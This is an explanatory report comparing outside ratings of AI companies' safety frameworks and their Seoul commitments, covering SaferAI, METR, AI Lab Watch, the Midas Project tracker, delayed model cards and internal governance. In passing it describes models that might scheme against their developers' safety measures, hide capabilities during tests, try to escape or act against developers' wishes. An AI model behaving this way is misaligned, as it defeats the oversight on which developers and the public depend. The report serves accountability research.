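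SaferAI's ratings add the most information at the top of the table, where METR's marks are identical. Microsoft and Anthropic both have all nine of METR's elements, but Anthropic's SaferAI score is nearly twice as high.

The median score is about halfway between the 10% a framework would get for barely acknowledging each practice on SaferAI's list and the 25% it would get for partially addressing each one.

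### The peer ceiling

SaferAI also calculates what a company would score if it matched the highest-scoring company on each of the 65 criteria, using the usual weights. This peer ceiling is 51%, almost three times the median. It was 53% in an earlier version of SaferAI's website, quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*

| Dimension | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
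|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |

The four ceilings average 51%, but the 28% ceiling for risk analysis looks too low. It equals OpenAI's score in that dimension, so it would be correct only if no company beat OpenAI on any criterion. But Meta scores higher for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent, and G42 scores 90% for its security thresholds, compared with OpenAI's 10%.

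The appendix gives ceilings for the two parts of the dimension: 23% for setting a risk tolerance, weighted at 35%, and 48% for putting it into practice, weighted at 65%. Their weighted average is about 39%, which would raise the overall ceiling to about 54%.

This correction affects one of the paper's arguments. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance has an adoption problem, because good practices exist but few companies use them, while risk analysis has an innovation problem, because good practices may not exist yet. They point out that companies can borrow committees and auditors from banking, but nobody has decades of experience measuring how dangerous an AI model is. With a ceiling of 39%, risk analysis would still be the dimension with the least to copy, but the gap between its median and its ceiling would be 22 points instead of 11, so companies could improve there too by copying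 each other.

The ceiling answers the objection that SaferAI asks for the impossible, because at least one company has already written down each practice that counts toward it. It is less certain that one company could adopt them all, and the researchers admit they don't know whether a practice that works for one company would work for another. The calculation is also biased upward because it takes the highest of twelve scores, so scoring a single company too generously can raise the ceiling.

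Writing a practice down is also easier than carrying it out. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leaders in capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. The leaders might have something to learn from the others, or the others might find strict promises easy to make because they don't expect to act on them soon. Naver's score offers some support for the second explanation. It received 90% for how often it would test its models, partly because of the quarterly goal that it has since dropped.

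### The weakest areas outside governance

**Unknown risks.** Most companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, usually from a list that includes weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. If a model is dangerous in some other way, the framework has no threshold to trigger new protections. SaferAI therefore checks whether companies do open-ended red teaming, in which experts try to get harmful behavior out of a model without working from a fixed list of harms.

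No company scores above 10% on identifying new risks. Amazon and G42 suggest that red teaming may reveal new risks, and Nvidia writes that it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes a process for finding them. Meta does better on monitoring for new risks after release, with workshops and periodic exercises. But it acts only when a model can carry out an entire threat scenario, and a model could do considerable damage before reaching that point.

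Researchers have published several methods, and OpenAI set up a workstream in its first framework to identify new categories of risk, so the gap isn't due to a lack of methods.

SaferAI found risk tolerance to be the weakest area in 2024, and all twelve companies still score below 25% on it. The finding held after a complete change of method, which makes it one of the most reliable in the ratings.

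Several companies describe the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI sets a much lower threshold for misuse, at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But neither company says what probability of such a disaster it would consider too high. Every useful model probably has some tiny chance of contributing to one, so an outsider can't use these definitions to judge whether a particular release exceeds the risk the company accepts.

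*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* illustrates the problem with an argument that SaferAI's staff have often run into. One person thinks a company's safeguards are too weak because a certain misuse of the model could kill more than a million people. Another replies that the chance of this is about 5%. The second person finds that acceptable because they think doing nothing would be at least as risky, but the first does not. Testing the model can't settle this disagreement. A company that sets a capability threshold has already judged how much risk is acceptable, even if it doesn't realize it.

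SaferAI concedes that there is little public research on how to get from a model's capabilities to a probability of harm, which supports the objection that any number would be a guess. But it argues that the nuclear industry's first risk estimates were also poor, and that they improved because experts had to publish their methods and others criticized them. The comparison has limits, since a reactor's design changes far less from year to year than an AI model's. Still, a company that calls a risk acceptable has already estimated it in some way, and critics can challenge that estimate only if they can see it.

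Safeguards against misuse, such as refusals and user monitoring, do little if the model itself acts against its developer's wishes. For this risk, known as loss of control, SaferAI looks for "assurance processes", meaning evidence that a model would not cause harm even though it could. The median score is 6%, the lowest median in risk treatment. OpenAI scores highest, at 30%.

Anthropic promises to develop "an affirmative case" for safety without explaining how it will do so. Google DeepMind says it is researching approaches, and OpenAI describes how a safe model would behave but not how it would measure that behavior.

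Companies deserve some leniency here, because nobody yet knows how to provide such evidence for a very capable model. They can write in more detail about security against theft, where ordinary cybersecurity methods apply. Amazon describes its security measures in nearly three pages, names the encryption standards it uses, and scores 74%.

That excuse doesn't apply to all the low scores. SaferAI also checks whether companies promise to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A company could make this promise now without any new research, but all twelve companies score 0% on this criterion.

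### Objections and SaferAI's answers

The most direct objection came from Google DeepMind, whose spokesperson told TIME that the reports "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". That is correct, since SaferAI now reads only the framework. Anthropic did not immediately reply to TIME's request for comment.

Stelling and colleagues say they chose practices that companies should document publicly, even if detailed promises expose the companies to legal liability, because that exposure is part of what makes a company accountable. They think a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

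This answer works for judging promises, but much less well for judging safety. If Google DeepMind has excellent unpublished procedures, its 20% still fairly describes its public commitments but is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. The researchers also acknowledge the opposite risk, that ratings may tempt companies to write impressive commitments for the sake of their reputation.

A high score doesn't show that a company's measures work, even if its commitments are sincere. Amazon scored 74% for security because it described its measures thoroughly, but SaferAI didn't test them by trying to break into Amazon's servers.

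Subjective judgment is a more serious problem than one might expect from the number of reviewers. One criterion asks whether a company has a clear policy to halt development when it can't achieve the necessary protections. xAI shares the top score of 50% with three other companies, although it writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", a commitment Stelling and colleagues describe as heavily hedged. Microsoft writes that it "will" pause development and deployment, but gets 25% or less. METR's readers, using the same documents, found conditions for halting development at Microsoft and none at xAI.

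SaferAI's own rule on discretionary language should favor Microsoft's sentence. The scores may have a good explanation, such as how closely each policy ties the halt to a specific threshold, and readers can check because SaferAI publishes its reasoning. But the case shows that two careful teams can disagree about whether a promise exists.

A single disputed score hardly changes a company's total. An average criterion carries about 1.5% of the weight, so raising one score from 25% to 50% adds roughly 0.4 points. Three such changes would close the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

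The weights, which are also SaferAI's judgment, matter more. Governance counts for 25% of the total. OpenAI averages 33% on the other three dimensions, compared with Anthropic's 29%, and would lead the ranking if governance counted for less than about 19%. Cohere's last place depends less on the weights, because it is last or joint last in three of the four dimensions.

The remaining objection is to the standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. They say low scores may be natural in a field this young. Aviation and nuclear power developed their risk-management practices over decades, largely by learning from accidents.

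The researchers think that AI companies can't rely on learning that way, because some accidents could be irreversible and capabilities can improve faster than safeguards. A model might also hide its capabilities during tests. The low scores can be explained by how young the field is, but on this view that isn't a reason to accept them.

Others have argued that a framework should mainly help a company learn, and that rigid promises can distort its judgment while the science is changing. Stelling and colleagues find that current frameworks suit experimentation better than accountability, without taking sides on what frameworks are for. But the Seoul signatories promised accountability as well as risk management, so vague wording counts against them even if it helps them learn.

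The companies did not promise at Seoul to meet SaferAI's standard. Commitment II asks them to set thresholds for intolerable risk but, unlike SaferAI's standard, doesn't require them to state a probability. Anthropic's 34% score from SaferAI is therefore not the share of its Seoul promises that it has kept.

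## Checking promises one by one: AI Lab Watch and the Seoul Commitment Tracker

SaferAI and METR compare what companies have written, so a company that published an excellent framework and then ignored it would keep the same marks from both. Two smaller projects tried to get closer to what companies do. Zach Stein-Perlman ran the website AI Lab Watch (2025) largely on his own, and the Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker grades companies on the Seoul promises themselves.

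### AI Lab Watch's list of commitments

AI Lab Watch has a page that lists what AI companies have promised and notes whether they followed through. It also has a scorecard that gives companies percentages for what they do about extreme risks. Stein-Perlman wrote that the page isn't connected to the scorecard. A company therefore doesn't automatically lose points for breaking a promise, and it gets credit for a sensible precaution even if it never promised to take it.

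Stein-Perlman thought promises were worth tracking because a company that announces a good practice is more likely to stick to it, and its competitors are more likely to copy it. A company that doubts a danger can still promise to act if certain warning signs appear, and it has to do little if they never do. If a precaution would be a burden for one company alone, it can promise to take it on condition that its rivals do the same.

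When he announced the page, he also named some promises that no company had made. One was to stop deploying a model once it had demonstrably tried to escape. Another was a concrete commitment to use outside auditors. The Seoul text doesn't contain the first promise, and it mentions outside evaluators only "as appropriate".

Stein-Perlman also went through the eight Seoul commitments when the governments announced them in May 2024 and noted which companies already complied. He worked from memory and asked readers for corrections, so his assessment is only a rough baseline.

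| Commitment | Stein-Perlman's view in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Google and Anthropic tested well for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI probably did too, but had not published details. Meta did some testing, but not enough. |
| II. Set thresholds | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had broad thresholds. Only Anthropic had largely turned one into specific tests. |
| III. Explain mitigations | The same three promised safeguards but were unclear about the details. |
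| IV. Act at a threshold | Anthropic would pause until it had the planned safeguards. OpenAI would pause as a last resort. Google would make a plan. |
| V. Keep investing | "Too meta to evaluate" |
| VI. Internal governance | "Too meta to evaluate" |
| VII. Be transparent | Anthropic would publish test methods and results "where possible". OpenAI was clearly failing. |
| VIII. Explain outsiders' role | No company did so explicitly. |

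None of these gaps broke a Seoul promise at the time, since the companies had until February 2025 to publish their frameworks. The table is more useful as a baseline. In May 2024 Stein-Perlman found nothing relevant to the first four commitments at twelve of the sixteen signatories, while ten of the sixteen had a framework by the deadline or within a day of it.

His complaint about OpenAI concerned an older promise, made in the company's own framework, to publish a scorecard of each model's risk levels. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in mid-May 2024, it announced that it had evaluated the model under the framework and found no more than medium risk. It did not publish the scorecard or the test results until August, so readers had to rely on the company's statement for almost three months while the model was in use.

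He was also unhappy that the Seoul text doesn't mention two of the dangers that worried him most. One is scheming, which is when a model pretends to go along with its developers while working against their safety measures. The other is the risk from a company using its own models internally before release. A company could therefore keep every Seoul promise and still neglect both dangers.

### The scorecard

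Stein-Perlman launched the current scorecard on 26 May 2025, replacing an older one. It covers seven companies, six of them Seoul signatories. The seventh is DeepSeek, which never signed. He sorted his criteria into seven categories and weighted them by how much they currently matter for safety and how much the public evidence reveals about them:

- **Risk assessment (27%):** testing whether models have dangerous capabilities, partly through uplift experiments, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.
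- **Scheming risk prevention (21%):** preparing to catch models that scheme, or to use them safely if the company can't rule scheming out.
- **Boosting safety research (14%):** publishing research on extreme risks and giving outside researchers mentoring and deep access to models.
- **Misuse prevention (12%):** preparing safeguards for the time when customers could use a model to cause a catastrophe.
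- **Preparation for extreme security (12%):** getting ready to protect model weights and code from the most capable attackers in the world.
- **Sharing risk information (8%):** telling others about incidents, risks and capabilities.
- **Planning (6%):** having a plan in case dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be difficult.

These were the scores of five of the companies on 13 July 2025, as published by AI Lab Watch:

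| Category | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing risk information | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% |
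| Planning | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Weighted total** | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** |

Microsoft scored 3% and DeepSeek 1%.

The totals are low partly because Stein-Perlman was grading companies on their readiness for much more dangerous models than they had. Almost no company scores above 10% on scheming, security or misuse, which together account for 45% of the total weight. About four-fifths of Anthropic's total comes from risk assessment and safety research.

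The category scores are useful for judging whether a company kept its Seoul promises, but the total is not. Risk assessment corresponds fairly well to Commitment I, and the misuse and security categories correspond to parts of Commitment III. Scheming and planning, which carry 27% of the weight, have no counterpart in the Seoul text, and none of the seven categories covers internal governance.

The Seoul text mentions safety research only in passing, but the category has a large effect on Meta's score. Nearly four of Meta's five points come from research. Without that category, Meta would score about 1% and fall behind xAI, which would score a little over 3%. Meta ranks fourth mostly because it publishes research, so the ranking is very little evidence of how it assesses and limits the risks of its own models.

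Stein-Perlman warned readers on the site, "I endorse the words more than the numbers", and called the scores and weights largely judgment calls. In the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site had so many numbers if Stein-Perlman didn't feel great about them. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value. Oliver Habryka, who had worked on the site's design, said the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

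Another commenter reasonably asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, and got no answer in the following three months. SaferAI at least describes each step of its scale, so a reader can argue that a company deserved 50% instead of 25%. It is much harder to argue whether Google DeepMind deserves 26% or 20% for planning.

OpenAI, the lowest of the three leaders, scores at least as high as Meta and xAI in every category, so no choice of weights could rank it below either of them. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind is less secure because Google DeepMind scores higher on scheming, security and planning.

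Besides the scorecard, Stein-Perlman also started a site on how companies test their models for dangerous capabilities. He argued in an article that the companies' reports on these tests mostly don't support their claims. That matters for Commitment I because a company can publish test results and declare its model safe without explaining how the results support that conclusion. A checker who only looks at whether a report exists would count this as success.

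Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025, so its scores reflect mid-2025, and companies have since released several generations of models. The closest check still being updated is the Future of Life Institute's index, which also grades companies on both their conduct and their documents. In the July 2026 edition, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic again came first, with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and it, DeepSeek and Mistral AI all got failing grades. The index is a better replacement for AI Lab Watch's scorecard than for its list of commitments, because it doesn't go through companies' promises one at a time.

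### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

Tyler Johnston, executive director of the Midas Project, announced the Seoul Commitment Tracker on 10 February 2025, the day the Seoul deadline expired. It is a report card on the sixteen original signatories, and the ITU cites it in its survey of AI governance. According to the press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

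The main finding was that ten of the sixteen companies had "failed to publicly fulfill every component" of the Seoul commitments. This must mean that each of the ten missed at least one component. The phrase could also mean that they fulfilled none, but the press release names Meta and xAI among the ten, and both had published something by the deadline.

The six F's probably went to the six original signatories that had no framework for severe risks. If so, the other four of the ten had each published a framework that the Midas Project judged incomplete. That would explain why the Midas Project found more companies falling short than a count based on METR's list, which requires only a published framework.

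xAI shows why publication alone might not satisfy a strict checker. Its document was a draft that applied only to future models not yet in development, and xAI said it would release a revised version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May 2025 that the three months had passed without one. This was an unusually easy promise to check because it had a date. xAI published the final version in August.

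The disclaimers in other frameworks are harder to judge. Meta's framework, from the same February, promises to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The Seoul text has no such exception, so the promise in Commitment IV to hold back a dangerous model applies whatever competitors do. There is a decent argument for Google DeepMind's condition, though, since safeguards do more good when rivals adopt them too.

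A lenient checker would say that a framework with a disclaimer like that keeps the promise, since the company published a framework that deals with the right subjects. A strict checker would say that a company can't keep an unconditional promise by making a conditional one. The strict reading seems closer to the text, but signatories may change their approach if they explain why in public, and Google DeepMind did give its reasons.

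In its tracker, the Midas Project found risk thresholds vague and incomplete across the board, even at companies with better grades, such as OpenAI and Microsoft. This criticism is partly about quality, but it also has some basis in Commitment II, which asks companies to explain how they decided on their thresholds and to give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. An outsider can check for both by reading a company's framework. The Midas Project also found strengths, such as the attention OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave to biological weapons, cybersecurity and deceptive models.

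Johnston told readers not to take the grades too seriously. He described the tracker as "one opinionated take" on the quality of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. A grade therefore combines at least two judgments, and a C could mean a good framework that the company neglects or a mediocre one that it follows. The count of ten out of sixteen is easier to interpret than the grades because it measures whether companies fulfilled the promise. It still depends on how strictly the Midas Project read each component.

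He found both compliance and quality much worse than he had hoped. He thought many people were counting on companies to compete on safety, but he sensed little urgency. Another idea was that companies would try different practices and regulators could adopt the best ones, but he thought the policies differed mostly in how vague they were. He planned to update the tracker as companies changed their policies, but the grades in the press release date from February 2025, so they don't reflect xAI's final framework or any of the 2026 revisions.

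### Two models released before their safety reports

The releases of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the best-known cases in which a company seemed to contradict its written promises. Each company published the safety documentation after releasing the model.

The eight numbered commitments don't mention model cards. The closest wording is in the introduction to the Seoul text, where signatories affirm that they will follow current best practices, including telling the public what their models can and cannot do and which uses are suitable. Commitment VII adds a general promise of transparency. Neither gives a deadline, so a company that publishes late can still say it kept its promise.

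xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card. Safety researchers at rival companies criticized it publicly within days. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's approach to safety irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing documentation reckless. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He did not give the results. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

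Hendrycks's reply addresses the accusation that xAI did not do the tests, but not the complaint that the public could not see what they had found. If xAI did the tests before release, it may well have kept Commitment I, which is about assessing risks. xAI's framework was still a draft, but that is not much of an excuse because the revised version was two months overdue by July.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, also without a model card, and within days made it available to free Gemini users. A Google product director said the company considered the release experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, but it said little about safety testing. On 28 April, Google added details of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

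In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises over this release, in an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers. It also said it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute only after the 25 March release.

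Much of the dispute is about what counts as a release. A model's risks depend on who can use it and what it can do, and an experimental model that anyone can use for free is just as available to someone with bad intentions as a finished one. Google's "experimental" label is partly reasonable, since a company may want to test a model with users before completing the paperwork. But if companies can postpone their safety reports by calling a release experimental, the promise to report is least useful in the first weeks, when outsiders know the least about the model.

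The parliamentarians had a weaker case on outside testing. Commitment I says that risk assessments should consider results from external evaluators "as appropriate", and gives home governments as one example. Google's home government is the US government. The company could give the British institute access after release, or not at all, without clearly breaking the commitment.

On the evidence, both companies fell short of what a reader would naturally take the promise of transparency to mean, but neither clearly broke the letter of the Seoul text. xAI's case is worse because its delay was about twice as long as Google's and it had already missed its own deadline for a final framework. Both companies eventually published model cards, so only a tracker that records dates will show that people used the models for weeks without them.

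### When companies report on themselves

Outsiders can also ask the companies, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) did for its index. In November 2025 it published a short verdict on how each company had followed up the Seoul commitments. It found that Anthropic and xAI had "substantially implemented" their frameworks and that OpenAI was still implementing its own. It could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs.

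The verdicts on Anthropic and xAI rest on the companies' own survey answers, which may be true but which nobody outside the companies has confirmed. A company that describes itself favorably can get a better verdict than one that leaves the question unanswered. This helps explain why xAI did better than Google DeepMind, even though xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card four months earlier.

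A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave xAI a D and placed it in a group of companies with major gaps in their safety frameworks and risk assessment disclosures. The two findings are compatible because a company can easily implement nearly all of a framework that requires little. Any measure of how far companies have kept their own promises therefore favors those that promised less, which is one reason to interpret it carefully.

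The institute's verdict on Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) appears to be mistaken. It recorded that the company had published a safety framework and was implementing it, but METR lists Z.ai among the signatories without one. The December index says only that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk. METR is the better source here because it links to the documents it counts.

### What a full score would take

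Researchers have scored another set of voluntary promises in much more depth. In July 2023 seven companies agreed to eight commitments with the White House, and nine more had joined by the following summer. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each specific enough that public evidence could show whether a company had met it. They checked all sixteen companies against every indicator, making 480 judgments in total.

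The companies scored 52% on average, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. They did worst on their promise to protect unreleased model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

Those zeros mean only that the researchers found no public evidence that would satisfy the indicators. The eleven companies may still have protected their weights, and companies have understandable reasons not to describe their defenses in detail. Like every other outside check, the study measures only what companies can be seen to do, but its indicators show readers which evidence is missing. A company that thinks its score is unfair can therefore see what it would have to publish to raise it.

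As far as is publicly known, nobody has done the same for the eight numbered Seoul commitments. With twenty signatories and a similar number of indicators, it would take about 600 judgments, and some of the wording would resist the method. A rubric might begin like this:

| Seoul promise | Possible indicator | Could public evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how thresholds were chosen (II) | The framework gives reasons for each threshold | Yes |
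| Give examples of intolerable risk (II) | The framework describes at least one specific situation | Yes |
| Explain outsiders' role, if any (VIII) | The company states who is involved, or that nobody is | Yes |
| Assess risks before deployment (I) | The company publishes results of tests done before release | Only if it publishes them |
| Do not deploy if risks stay too high (IV) | The company holds back a model that fails this condition | Rarely |
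| Assign sufficient resources (VI) | None without a standard for "sufficient" | No |

Commitment VII exempts dangerous or commercially sensitive information, which makes scoring even harder because a checker who finds no evidence can't conclude that the company broke its promise. The White House researchers could give a zero for missing evidence because they were scoring public conduct. Scoring the Seoul commitments the same way would sometimes penalize a company for withholding information it had openly reserved the right to withhold.

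The amount of work required is probably another reason. AI Lab Watch depended on one person and ended when he stopped working on it. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit, covered sixteen companies within days of the deadline, which left little time to make and document hundreds of judgments.

Some of this checking has already been done, however. The best practices affirmed in the Seoul text's introduction repeat the eight White House commitments almost word for word, from testing by outside experts to labeling AI-generated images. Ten of the twenty Seoul signatories also made the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. For these ten, the White House study's scores also apply to the introduction to the Seoul text, though the study's evidence stops in December 2024, two months before the Seoul deadline.

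## What each check found about internal governance

For Commitment VI, the promise on internal governance, METR tested whether each company had promised any oversight, while SaferAI scored how much oversight it had promised and how firmly. METR found accountability in all twelve published frameworks. SaferAI gave the same twelve companies a median score of 20% for risk governance, ranging from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. Both findings can be right, although the checks seem to contradict each other more on this commitment than on any other.

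METR counts several measures as accountability, including rules on who is responsible, ways of making staff comply, scrutiny by outside experts, and disclosure of test results. A company doesn't need all of them, so it can get the mark for promising to disclose something even if it never explains who inside the company decides about risk.

SaferAI has twenty criteria for governance alone, and doing very well on one earns a company no credit on the others, so any company that covers governance in a paragraph or two will get a low average.

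### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind has METR's mark for accountability, but SaferAI scored its governance at 11%, the third lowest of the twelve companies. The only passage METR quotes for Google DeepMind under accountability is about informing outsiders. If a model reaches one of the company's capability thresholds and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aim[s] to share information with appropriate government authorities" where this would help the development of safe AI. It may also consider telling other organizations.

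This counts as a kind of transparency, so METR's mark is defensible. But Google DeepMind doesn't identify the authorities or promise to tell them, and nothing in the passage is about who is responsible inside the company.

Anthropic's passage is much longer and mostly about the company itself. Anthropic promises to keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for making sure the framework is well designed and carried out. Employees can report possible breaches to this officer anonymously. Anthropic also promises to pay an outside party about once a year to review whether it followed the framework's main procedures. A presence test gives this passage the same single mark as Google DeepMind's sentence about governments.

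SaferAI divides governance into six parts. These are the two companies' scores, from the paper by Stelling and colleagues:

| Part | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 50% | 13% |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 35% | 14% |
| Audit | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Oversight by the board and other bodies | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Risk culture | 10% | 63% | 12% |
| Transparency | 5% | 72% | 15% |
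| **Total** | | **49%** | **11%** |

Google DeepMind's passage on governments falls under one of the three transparency criteria, so it affects less than 2% of the governance score. Stelling and colleagues give the company 50% on that criterion in their text and 10% in their appendix, but even the higher figure adds less than one percentage point to the total. Nearly half of Google DeepMind's 11% comes from its descriptions of how it makes deployment decisions and tracks risks.

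Google DeepMind says "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review its yearly assessment of whether it has adhered to its framework. This is better evidence of internal accountability under Commitment VI than the passage on governments, but METR quotes it under updates instead of accountability. SaferAI gave it only a little credit because a reader can't tell which bodies these are or what they can do. The company's oversight bodies outside the board now score 10%. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists their score as 50% in July 2025, when the framework still named three councils.

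### What the twelve companies promise

The table summarizes the main promises in the passages that METR quotes under accountability, next to SaferAI's governance scores.

| Company | Main promises | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An officer oversees the framework, staff can report breaches anonymously, and outsiders review compliance | 49% |
| G42 | A committee of four senior staff oversees the framework and investigates reported breaches | 38% |
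| OpenAI | The company records its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and investigates reported breaches | 35% |
| Microsoft | Executives decide on each deployment, subject to internal audit and board oversight | 24% |
| Nvidia | Separate risk teams can intervene in development and product launches | 23% |
| Amazon | Senior leaders review the safeguards and make the go/no-go decision | 22% |
| Naver | A working group takes issues to the board or a risk committee, which decides | 17% |
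| xAI | The company designates risk owners and may take certain steps in an emergency | 16% |
| Meta | A leadership team approves a model or asks for more tests or safeguards | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | The company aims to tell governments about certain severe risks | 11% |
| Magic | A member of staff reports to the board every quarter | 10% |
| Cohere | The chief scientist has the final say on whether a product is safe | 7% |

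Eleven of these twelve companies, all but Google DeepMind, describe a task assigned to someone inside the company. If Google DeepMind's yearly review counts, all twelve have written at least something about internal accountability. METR's finding therefore holds even on the narrower subject of Commitment VI.

Cohere has the lowest governance score, although its promise is one of the clearest. Its chief executive has delegated the final decision on safety to the chief scientist, which assigns the most important of the responsibilities covered by Commitment VI. SaferAI scores Cohere low because it has written almost nothing else about governance, and because a chief scientist is unlikely to provide independent oversight of the company's own models.

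Magic's score on one of SaferAI's criteria looks a little harsh. The criterion is whether a company specifies what risk information its board and senior managers regularly get, in what form and how often. Magic promises its board a quarterly report on how it is implementing the framework and how its models perform on certain benchmarks, but SaferAI gives it only 10%. Amazon gets 50% for promising to report to senior leaders when a model exceeds a threshold, which may never happen. Raising Magic to 50% would add only about one point to its governance score.

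### Who decides, who objects and who audits

SaferAI's standard comes from industries that separate three jobs. Some people are responsible for a risk and make decisions about it. Others advise and challenge them. Auditors, independent of both groups, check whether the whole process works. These industries separate the jobs because people who want to release a product are poorly placed to judge whether it is safe enough.

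The table gives the best and median scores on ten of the twenty criteria. Stelling and colleagues report some of the medians, and the others can be calculated from the scores in their appendix.

| What SaferAI looks for | Best score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | 75% (six companies) | 63% |
| Named owners for each risk | 75% (Microsoft) | 10% |
| A risk committee of managers | 90% (G42) | 0% |
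| An executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | 0% |
| A group that advises management on risk | 90% (OpenAI) | 5% |
| People who can challenge management | 50% (OpenAI, G42, Nvidia) | 10% |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | 0% |
| External audit | 90% (G42) | 10% |
| A board committee that oversees risk | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) | 0% |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 90% (Anthropic, G42) | 5% |

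Companies have written most about who approves a model and on what basis. At least nine of the twelve score 50% or more for these go/no-go rules. Companies have written very little about people who could object to the decision or check it afterwards, which is the main reason the median governance score is so low.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model's capabilities and remaining risks, then makes recommendations to the company's leaders. SaferAI gives the group 90% as an advisory body, but gives OpenAI only 50% for having people who can challenge management, because the leaders can also make decisions without the group. However, a committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports from the leaders, and the full board can reverse a decision.

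Among the twelve companies, SaferAI accepts only Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer as close to an executive risk officer. Ideally, an executive risk officer makes sure that the process works but does not own the risk. Anthropic's officer approves training and deployment decisions and shares the final decision with the chief executive, so the officer helps make some of the decisions that an independent risk officer would question. Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear whether the role oversees the process or owns the risk, and give it 75%.

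G42's committee consists of its chief responsible AI officer, its head of responsible AI, its head of technology risk and its general counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them is in charge of building or selling models. Meta gets 25% for a leadership team that approves releases, and nearly all the other companies get nothing for such a committee.

Seven companies score 0% for internal audit. Microsoft has the highest score, 50%, because of one sentence that places its framework under the company's general governance procedures, including "independent internal audit". The sentence doesn't specify whether the auditors assess the risks and safeguards or only check whether staff followed the procedures.

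G42 promises annual external audits of its compliance and scores 90%. Anthropic scores 75% for its yearly external review, which it limits to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewers could confirm that Anthropic wrote a risk report before releasing a model without judging whether the report's conclusion was right. That would still help outsiders, who currently can't confirm that the report was written before the release.

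SaferAI gives OpenAI and Naver the same 90% score for board oversight, though OpenAI's promise is much stronger. OpenAI explains what its board committee can review and request, and lets the board overturn decisions. At Naver, the board or the risk management committee makes the final decisions on issues that a working group raises, so the board may never hear of an issue the group doesn't raise. SaferAI's score here mostly reflects whether the board has a body with an active role, rather than what that body can do.

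Anthropic's promises about raising concerns are unusually specific. They include protecting employees from retaliation, letting them take complaints about the officer to the board, and limiting contracts that would stop them from criticizing its safety practices. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI each score 75% on this criterion, while most of the others score 10% or less.

Those low scores may no longer reflect what companies do. California's SB 53, in a passage quoted by METR, requires large developers to give certain staff an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic dangers. A company covered by the law must provide one even if its framework doesn't mention it.

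### Does SaferAI ask for too much?

A company could object that it never promised most of this, since SaferAI's standard asks for more than Commitment VI does.

Leaving out the parts of the score that go furthest beyond Commitment VI shows how much this matters. The two remaining parts, "decision-making" and "advice and challenge", correspond fairly well to assigning roles and responsibilities, and carry 45% of the governance weight. If only these two counted, the median would rise from 20% to about 25%. Google DeepMind would get about 13% and Cohere about 5%. Nvidia would gain the most, reaching about 40%, roughly level with OpenAI.

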